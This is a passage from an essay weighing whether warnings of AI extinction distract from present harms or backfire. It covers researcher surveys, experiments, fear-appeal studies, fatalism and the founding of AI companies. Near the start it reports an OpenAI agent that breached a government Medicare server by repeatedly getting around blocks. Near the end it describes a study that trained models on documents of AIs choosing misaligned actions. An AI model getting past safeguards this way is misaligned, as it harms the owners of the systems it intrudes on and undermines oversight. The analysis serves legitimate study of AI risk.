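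Both OpenAI and the government responded slowly. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off inbox at the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. Information Age found that another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long.

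Korman argues that "the doomers" are themselves the risk, because companies that think like them neglect the security work that protects people from the AI they already have. He traces this neglect to defining superintelligence as an AI clever enough to get past any security control. By that definition no control can hold it, so people who fear such a system put their hopes in alignment, which means making an AI want what its makers want. He quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote that in the long run the only recourse is to make these systems not want to do bad things.

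He is right that the breach didn't require a superintelligence. A public server had a flaw, OpenAI let a capable agent loose on the internet with few safeguards, and its warning sat unread in an inbox. The argument from definition also fails for weaker systems, since someone can think a firewall would have contained this agent without believing one would contain a superintelligence. Roon's remark was about the long run.

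But the breach also supports Korman's opponents. Albanese said the agent kept meeting blocks and finding ways around them. It was pursuing a harmless goal by means its makers had not intended. People who worry about misalignment have in mind an AI that does this with more skill and for higher stakes. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs for what it called "misaligned model activity", so looking for misalignment exposed a security failure that had apparently gone unnoticed for nearly two months. Korman could fairly answer that proper monitoring would have caught the agent the same day.

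The case therefore shows that ordinary dangers are real, but it gives little support to the claim that fear of extinction caused the neglect. Companies that had never heard of superintelligence have also left servers unpatched and been slow to admit breaches.

### What AI researchers worry about

Critics often cite AI researchers' own worries. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 written answers they received in June and July 2024, only 3% named existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the loss of jobs.

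A different survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, seems to show the opposite. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The "over half" that Alexander quoted is at the top of that range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so at most half of them gave 10% or more. The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very large numbers.

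Both results can be true because they measure different things. A researcher asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe might say 10%, but if asked what worries her most, she may well say fake videos, because she is nearly certain that AI will fill the next election with them. Many respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues held mixed views of this kind. About 68% thought that good outcomes from AI better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

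Letting each person name only one worry also makes every worry look small. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the London answers, published the full list. Only 4.5% of answers mentioned bias, 4.0% privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Existential risk, at 3.4%, came well ahead of Korman's own subject. If a low percentage were a reason to talk less about a danger, people should also talk less about fraud and security.

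The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of the people counted were surely not thinking of extinction. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% is an incomplete measure. But merging categories also supports the critics. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worry about what people do with AI was at least twice as common as worry about what AI might do by itself.

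O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys like the one by Grace and colleagues. They say that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they could foresee it and hides how uncertain they are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues concede that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. The London survey also has weaknesses, since it was in English only and had a response rate of 7.6%. People with strong views may be more likely to reply to either team, and who replies can greatly affect the results. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

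Both surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026. In November of that year, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Researchers could want this for reasons other than extinction, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they find AI's large-scale risks unimportant.

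### Likelier is not the same as worse

Suppose that faulty medical AI is certain to kill 10,000 people over the next ten years, and that there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills all eight billion people in the same period. The medical deaths are a thousand times likelier. But the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- faulty medical AI: 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 deaths
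- extinction: 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths

Extinction is the less likely danger, but its expected harm is 800 times greater. The chance of extinction would have to fall to one in 800,000 for the two dangers to have equal expected harm, even without counting the people who would never be born.

This doesn't yet settle where the next $10 million should go, because that depends on how much good the money would do. Suppose it would pay for hospital testing that prevents half of the medical deaths, saving 5,000 lives. To do as much good in expectation, $10 million of research on extinction would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 1.6 million. A hospital can count its deaths before and after the testing, but nobody can measure whether a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by that much, or even at all.

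Critics would do better to argue that the other dangers are easier to work on than that they are likelier. People know how to test a medical tool or patch a server, and they can see whether it worked. Others reply that nobody will learn how to make a superintelligence safe unless somebody starts before the results can be measured. People also disagree about whether to judge risks by multiplying very small chances by very large losses, which matters most when someone proposes to halt a technology on that basis.

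Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" assumes that extinction is unlikely, which is the point in dispute. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million will think a parliamentary hearing on extinction wastes a day that could have gone to fraud, while someone who puts it at one in five will think the hearing on fraud is the distraction. A person who is certain that everyone will be dead in ten years has little reason to care about harms that take twenty years to build up. If that person ignores algorithmic bias, any mistake is in the forecast.

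### Does one worry crowd out another?

The other premise, that extinction talk diverts attention, is about cause and effect. Swoboda and colleagues set out a formal version of the argument, which they put together from what critics had said in newspapers, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they advocate self-regulation. It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks. It leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI.
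2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but executives elsewhere have also been prominent in debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies played risks down. AI companies also talk about present problems. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people in early 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.

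Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence largely fails to support the argument. They admit some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased and abusive text out of training data, for example, is a sensible priority for someone worried about today's models but may do nothing about a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral observers, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

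Their formal version is also easier to refute than the one critics need. Three of the four effects work through companies or politicians with something to gain. Showing that those people behave the same way for other reasons doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the public might only be able to worry about so much. But some people who complain about distraction work in the industry. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. If talk of extinction were simply good for AI companies, they would have had less reason to object.

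Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction draws attention from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not fit a theory to the results afterwards.

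Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

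If people had only a limited amount of worry, those who had just read about extinction should have cared less about immediate harms. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on each rating.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
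| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none were true, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck, so the researchers adjusted the P values for the number of tests.

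The headlines worked as intended, making people who read them think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster. Only one of the seven results on immediate harms suggested distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (adjusted P = 0.051). It would be wrong to dismiss this result for missing the usual 0.05 threshold by 0.001, but it is more doubtful because it did not recur. When Hoes and Gilardi measured the same thing in Study 3, they found a small rise. The average of the two studies, weighted equally, is a drop of about 0.15 points.

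Six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate harms were increases, but only the 0.18 increase in Study 1 was statistically significant after adjustment. That effect, too, was smaller in Study 3. If anything, reading about extinction may make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

People also remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so. They gave the two kinds of harm about the same score for impact, even though extinction would be far worse, which suggests that a ten-point scale is too crude to compare them well.

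Evidence from outside the experiments supports the same conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers in their study with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups were most worried about disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth concern was worse customer service. People in Britain were therefore still worried about fraud and privacy in the year of the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk.

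### Where attention is limited

A person can be very worried about two dangers at once, but legislatures have limited time, foundations limited money and newspapers limited space, so they may have to choose between them. The experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read five headlines, so they can't show how years of such headlines affect the people who decide what to fund, regulate or report. The headlines also concerned existential threats in general, and repeated claims that everyone will certainly die might have a different effect.

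In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors argued that the doomsday story lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI's risks and how to regulate them, and shuts other people out. They also said that the story feeds a race between nations. That objection is about investment and rivalry, and it does not depend on whether the story distracts people from other risks.

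Lennard made a similar case in The Intercept three years later, in the week after Coxon's resignation. By then Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for people who would rather not address the harm their products already do. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

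Her argument is about who benefits from the warnings, but a warning can be convenient for an executive without affecting the public. If the warnings distracted people, opposition to data centres and classroom AI should have weakened once they began. They evidently did not prevent that opposition from growing, since the growth she describes came after more than three years of prominent extinction warnings.

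Legislators have kept working on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring the developers of frontier models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another requiring the operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

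These examples rule out the claim that extinction talk has pushed other harms off the agenda, but it may still have reduced the attention those harms receive. Nobody knows how many more laws on present harms California would have passed if campaigners had never mentioned extinction. Counting laws by subject wouldn't show this either, and would treat a minor labelling rule as equal to a ban. Comparing how much time committees spent on each subject before and after a surge of extinction talk would be more informative. The 2023 summit in Britain is probably the clearest case of a trade-off, because its organisers had only two days and gave existential risk the most emphasis. Swoboda and colleagues defend that choice on the grounds that international meetings are for problems no country can solve alone. They compare it to a climate summit, where governments discuss warming more than local air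 pollution.

The best-known attempt to measure whether talk of extinction diverts attention from other AI dangers is Grunewald's, from 2023, as reported by Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald found that as concern about existential risk grew, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms rose or held steady, organisations working on AI ethics still received money, and policymakers did not ignore current harms. But ChatGPT had just increased interest in AI generally, so interest in AI ethics could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. The data also end before the much larger public argument of 2026.

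Diversion is most plausible among funders and researchers. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on superintelligence can't give the same million to a group that audits welfare algorithms, and a doctoral student who writes a thesis on one subject can't spend those years on the other. But how much is lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the foundation exists because its donor fears extinction, the welfare group would not have received the money anyway. If a government research council moves money within a fixed AI budget from auditing to superintelligence, auditing loses the full amount. Funding totals by subject don't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to follow particular budgets over time and ask the people in charge what they had turned down.

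Coxon's warning "soon dominated headlines and cable news", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That coverage must have displaced other stories, but not necessarily stories about AI's other harms. Editors might otherwise have led with an election or a war, and readers newly anxious about AI may want to read more about all its dangers. News of the Medicare breach broke two weeks after Coxon resigned. The breach was an intrusion into a statistics website, and no patient lost any data. It might well have been a small story in a quieter month, but the prime minister announced it himself to reporters in New York.

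That sequence fits the view that the two kinds of concern reinforce each other. Swoboda and colleagues think that attention to a risk as large as extinction encourages people to consider the many ways AI could go wrong, and gives regulators more reason to act now. This is most believable where one measure addresses both concerns. If there had been a legal duty to report serious incidents within days, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach in August instead of September. Such a duty would help both an official who cares only about the security of health data and one who fears that agents are learning to evade control. According to Information Age, the breach has already led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for the AI safety law that ministers want to introduce in 2027.

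When no single measure addresses both extinction and the likelier dangers, someone has to choose which to fund. Researchers learn almost nothing about whether a superintelligence would obey its makers from testing a welfare algorithm for bias, and a method for reading a frontier model's goals will not help anyone get their benefits back. In these cases the two sides disagree about priorities within a particular budget, and they could settle more of that disagreement by comparing what each programme would achieve than by arguing about who is distracting whom.

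## Do people who expect disaster stop trying to prevent it?

Talk of extinction might also weaken the effort to prevent it. Pinker argued this in 2018, in an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* that he adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. The greatest danger of "apocalyptic thinking", he wrote, is that reasonable people will decide humanity is finished and give up. "If humanity is screwed," he asked, "why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" He was mainly worried about climate change and nuclear war, and he compared the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K computer bug. But his reasoning, the fatalism argument, applies to AI as well:

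1. People hear that AI will certainly destroy humanity, and they believe it.
2. They conclude that nothing they do can change the outcome.
3. Fewer of them study the danger, pay for research or press governments to act.
4. The danger grows.

If every step holds, a false belief in doom could help to make itself true, as Amodei warns.

The second step follows from the unconditional claim. It does not follow from a high p(doom). The value of an effort depends on how much it changes the odds:

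value of trying = P(disaster, if nobody tries) − P(disaster, if people try).

Trying to prevent extinction is pointless only if it doesn't change the chance of extinction. Suppose a campaign for a treaty would cut that chance from 90% to 89%. With eight billion people alive, the campaign would save 80 million lives in expectation, as many as a cut from 10% to 9%.

The conditional claim leaves people the option of not building superintelligence, but it could still discourage some of them. A researcher who hopes to make present methods safe might decide she is wasting her time, and someone who accepts the claim but thinks no government will ever stop the companies is close to fatalism. Frightened people may also hear "almost certain" as "certain". Pinker's claim was about how people react, and he cited a survey to support it.

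### The survey behind the argument

Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. About 54% thought there was at least an even chance that our way of life would end within 100 years, and 24% thought the same about humans being wiped out. Participants then said whether they agreed with various statements about the future.

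Pinker correctly reported that most (52%) of those who expected our way of life to end agreed that the future looks grim and that people must therefore concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. But he left out that 79% of the same group agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future. Participants could agree with both statements, and at least 31% of the group did.

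| Share who agreed | Everyone | End of our way of life: below 50% | 50% or more | Extinction: below 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on looking after ourselves | 48% | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 34% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| Transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a better world | 68% | 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

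People who thought extinction likely were 16 percentage points more likely to agree with a statement that we should look after ourselves. Part of that gap comes from the wording, because the statement opens with the claim that the future looks grim, which gives an optimist who cares only about his own family a reason to reject it. Support for transforming our way of life was almost the same whatever people expected.

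The survey is therefore weak evidence for or against Pinker. People can agree that the world must change without acting on it, and Randle and Eckersley did not ask what anyone had done. Their published comparison also groups people who saw an even chance of extinction with people who were sure of it, while the fatalism argument is only about people who are sure. Randle and Eckersley thought that fear might drive a much greater effort, or that a loss of hope might leave people to rely on themselves.

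Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, checked Pinker's other sources in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019) and traced the line about humanity being "screwed" to Kai Bird's review of a book on nuclear weapons. Bird told Torres that he had not meant "Armageddon is inevitable", although he did think that somebody would probably use nuclear weapons again. Pinker was therefore wrong to use him as an example of a fatalist. But the mistake gives Pinker's worry some support, because it shows how easily a reader can take a grim warning for a claim that all is lost.

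Torres's longer reply, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, compares the usual warning to a doctor telling a patient that she has a 50% chance of dying unless she changes how she lives. That is very different from telling her she will die whatever she does. Torres could not think of one notable scholar of existential risk who says humanity is doomed whatever it does.

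Pinker also mentioned "collapse anxiety", the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's name for the fear that civilisation may implode and nobody can do anything about it. In the second part of the critique, Torres finds no data behind Easterbrook's idea that this fear makes Americans unhappy. Torres writes that fear of extinction drew them into the field and also motivates David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. These two examples are weak evidence, because anyone who despaired and gave up would not be working in the field. Torres quotes Pinker's sentence about the survey but doesn't mention the 79%, which would have been a better answer.

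### What frightening messages do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in campaigns about smoking, disease and other personal dangers. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte offered an influential account of why some of these messages work and others fail. According to Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people first judge the threat, and they ignore the message if the threat seems minor or remote. If the threat frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out.

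People who believe that an action would work and that they can take it try to control the danger. Someone afraid of skin cancer, for example, buys sunscreen. People who think the action is useless or beyond them try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. People who are moderately confident that they can protect themselves do more as the threat seems to grow, until it seems greater than anything they could do about it. Past this critical point, as Witte calls it, they stop trying to control the danger and start trying to control their fear.

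Witte's model gives the fatalism argument a plausible mechanism. Human extinction is about as large a threat as anyone could describe, and most listeners have no simple way to protect themselves from a superintelligence, so the model predicts that many of them will stop listening. It also predicts that people who can do something about the threat will respond differently. For example, a machine learning student could join a research group, and a senator could introduce a bill.

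A calm message can fail as well. In 1988 the American government urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded. Witte argues that this was because people did not feel threatened. MIRI's leaders could cite this case to defend their own bluntness.

One of Witte's examples fits AI badly. She lists angry protest by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear rather than danger. But if the danger of AI comes from companies that governments could restrain, protest may be one of the few ways ordinary people can reduce it.

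*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw such a message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of those in the comparison groups. In 89 of the studies, the messages mentioned death.

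Frightening messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective or that they could do it. Messages without either assurance were weaker but did not backfire, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages did. They also did not find that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones, a pattern that Witte's critical point would suggest for people with middling confidence.

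These results count against the idea that fear in itself paralyses people. They are much weaker evidence about the unconditional claim that everyone will die whatever people do. Researchers in this field study messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it, and the unconditional claim includes no such advice. The conditional claim is much closer to what they tested, because it includes advice not to build the AI.

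A later analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), separated the two kinds of assurance. It covered 158 comparisons of frightening messages with milder messages or none, involving 19,736 people. The effects are again in standard deviations.

| What the message said about the recommended action | Average effect |
|---|---|
| It works | 0.35 |
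| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 0.23 |
| You can do it | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 0.09 |

Telling people that the action works roughly doubled the effect, while telling them that they could do it made no clear difference. The figures for discouraging messages are less certain because they come from only 17 and 10 comparisons, and the second can't be distinguished from zero. The discouragement was also mild. One study reminded people that they can catch HIV even while using a condom, which is much less discouraging than telling them that nothing can save them.

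If this result carries over to AI, people who warn of extinction should spend more time explaining why a treaty or a safety test would work, and less time telling each listener that she can make a difference. But it may not carry over well. About 80% of the messages concerned health, where a person who follows the advice protects herself. The average effect across the 11 comparisons on environmental and social problems was just 0.06. AI is more like those problems, because individuals can't protect themselves from a superintelligence and the outcome depends on what companies and governments do.

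Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear did more to change what people thought of vaccines than what they intended to do. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. It tested a flipchart about tetanus and found that adding a frightening message made no difference.

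### Sharing more and doing less

The best experimental evidence for Pinker comes from research on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message, meant to arouse negative emotions, raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%. By comparison, the largest increases from any method were 2.3% for belief in climate change and 2.6% for support for climate policies.

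Participants could also choose to do some dull work to have trees planted. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which uses data from the same experiment, describes the work as searching screens for particular combinations of numbers. None of the 11 methods led people to do more of this work, and the gloomy message led them to do less. That message also reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change.

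A critic of "doomerism" would expect this pattern of more talk and less work. But gloom may not be the reason for the drop in tree planting, because several of the methods reduced it. People who had just done a climate exercise may have had less patience for a tedious task. A few minutes of number-searching is also a poor proxy for a career in AI safety or a year of campaigning.

Sharing may matter more for AI than it did in this experiment. Planting a tree helps the climate a little even if nobody hears about it, but an ordinary person can do little about superintelligence except through politics, and politicians notice what millions of people are sharing. The calls for action in Congress came after Coxon's posts had spread.

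The result for sceptics is more troubling for AI campaigners, because a halt or a treaty would need support from many people who are not yet convinced. If gloomy messages about AI affect sceptics as gloomy messages about the climate did, they could reduce that support even while drawing attention from people who already agree.

### When the subject is AI

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes and discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys.

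The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

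Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of only two or three people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. So the audience became more pessimistic but also a little more insistent that somebody should act, which fatalists would have had no reason to be.

The study is still a weak test. The speaker was a co-author and wanted people to agree with him. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and nearly everyone already agreed about the priority, so agreement could not rise much. People can also want governments to act while feeling that they can do nothing themselves. Kestin and Soares asked about beliefs within minutes of the event. It would have been more useful to ask three months later whether anyone had written to a politician, given money or changed jobs.

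The 70% is less fatalistic than it looks because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone could answer 95% and still be fairly hopeful because they expect governments to intervene.

In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, about six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. More than half wanted more control, so they don't seem resigned. But Pew asked about AI in everyday life, and someone who can't avoid using a bank's chatbot may have no opinion about whether AI will cause human extinction. To test the fatalism argument, a pollster would have to ask the same people how likely they think disaster is, whether anyone can prevent it, and what they have done about it.

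### "Death with Dignity"

Critics looking for a text that preaches despair often cite Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post of 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Having called survival unattainable, he proposed that people should try instead to help humanity die with more dignity, and he defined dignity in a way that requires them to keep working. A person earns it by raising humanity's log odds of survival:

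log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of survival.

Doubling a small chance of survival adds about one unit of dignity, so raising it from 1% to 2% adds as much as raising it from one in a million to two in a million. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and he answers that it doesn't, because giving up would not improve the odds. He also warns against staking everything on a far-fetched scheme on the grounds that everyone is dead if it fails.

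The post therefore asks for effort, and critics who present it as advice to give up have misread it. They have a better case that it is likely to discourage effort anyway. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% saves 80 million lives in expectation, while raising it from one in a million to two in a million saves 8,000. A reader who cares about lives has far less reason to work on the second, even though it earns the same dignity. Yudkowsky meant dignity to motivate people when the ordinary motive of saving lives had almost gone, but many readers will remember the title and the claim that survival is unattainable better than they remember the logarithmic scale.

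The field of AI safety grew quickly, but it should have struggled to recruit if despair had spread widely among the people best placed to help. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked in the field in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical research doubled from 300 to 600, and the number working on policy and other non-technical matters rose from 100 to 500. These counts are rough, and a later count may be higher simply because it found more organisations.

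These figures make it hard to believe that predictions of doom have driven most people out of the field. They don't rule out some harm, though, because ChatGPT appeared in the same period and brought the subject far more money and attention. The field might have grown even faster if its best-known pessimist had sounded more hopeful. Growth was faster outside technical research, perhaps because people who came to doubt present methods moved into policy instead of giving up, but governments' new interest in AI would also explain it.

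Some people who expect disaster have given up parts of their own futures but still work to prevent it. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported on students who had left Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology out of fear of advanced AI. One of them, who had worried that she might not live to graduate, became a writer for the Center for AI Safety. Soares has stopped saving for retirement but continues to campaign. Such people join organisations and give interviews, so they are much more likely to appear in an article than a student who reads the same warnings and stops caring.

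Coxon criticised a different kind of fatalism inside the AI companies, which is only the belief that somebody will build superintelligence regardless. A person can believe this and still think humanity has good odds of survival, but the belief discourages what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, which is to stop building.

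## Can warnings of disaster make disaster likelier?

Critics have proposed four other ways warnings could backfire, even if nobody despairs. Warnings might bring money and rivals into AI, give models examples of hostile AI to learn from, provoke a political reaction against safety measures, or make people distrust later warnings. These are listed from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The best evidence concerns how the leading AI companies began.

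### Money and rivalry

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. He says their announcements that language models were about to change the world gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology. Amodei then refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. After Coxon resigned, Marcus added that venture capitalists invest billions more every time somebody says AI will kill everyone.

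Marcus's essay gives no investment figures, but accounts from OpenAI's founders support part of his case. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google to build it first. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many of them in general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

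Anthropic has similar roots. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. He later worked on safety at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who pays for research on existential risk, led its first funding round.

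Fear of AI therefore helped create two of the companies now racing to build it. Whether this made disaster likelier is less clear. Google was already working on AI, and somebody with less interest in safety might have started a rival instead. People also drew different conclusions from the same fear. In 2017 Amodei, worried about an arms race, hired the lawyer Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI form a coalition of laboratories and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

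The founders believed something milder than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Someone convinced that superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone has no reason to start a company to build it, but someone who thinks the outcome depends on who builds it may have a strong one. The founding histories therefore count against the moderate view, that AI is dangerous but careful people can manage it, more than against claims of certain disaster. Yudkowsky still played a part, because people can accept his premise that AI will be enormously powerful without accepting his conclusion that nobody should build it.

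Marcus's claim about later investment is weaker. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January 2023. The pause letter followed in March and the Statement on AI Risk in May. Investors had seen millions of people using ChatGPT, which is enough to explain their interest. But warnings may still have contributed indirectly, since ChatGPT might not have appeared in 2022 if people worried about AI had not founded OpenAI seven years earlier.

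The claim about governments has the least support, although *Nature*'s editors also thought that talk of doom feeds a race between nations. Marcus says only that hype "perhaps" explains part of Hegseth's behaviour, and he cites no official who wanted AI because of a warning about extinction. An army can want software that sorts intelligence reports without believing that the software will become a superintelligence.

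### Text that teaches models to misbehave

A language model learns by predicting text, much of it from the internet. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. If someone tells the model it is an AI assistant, it may predict what the AIs in those texts would do and act accordingly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

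Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. In one model's documents, AIs in risky situations chose misaligned actions, and in the other's they chose aligned ones.

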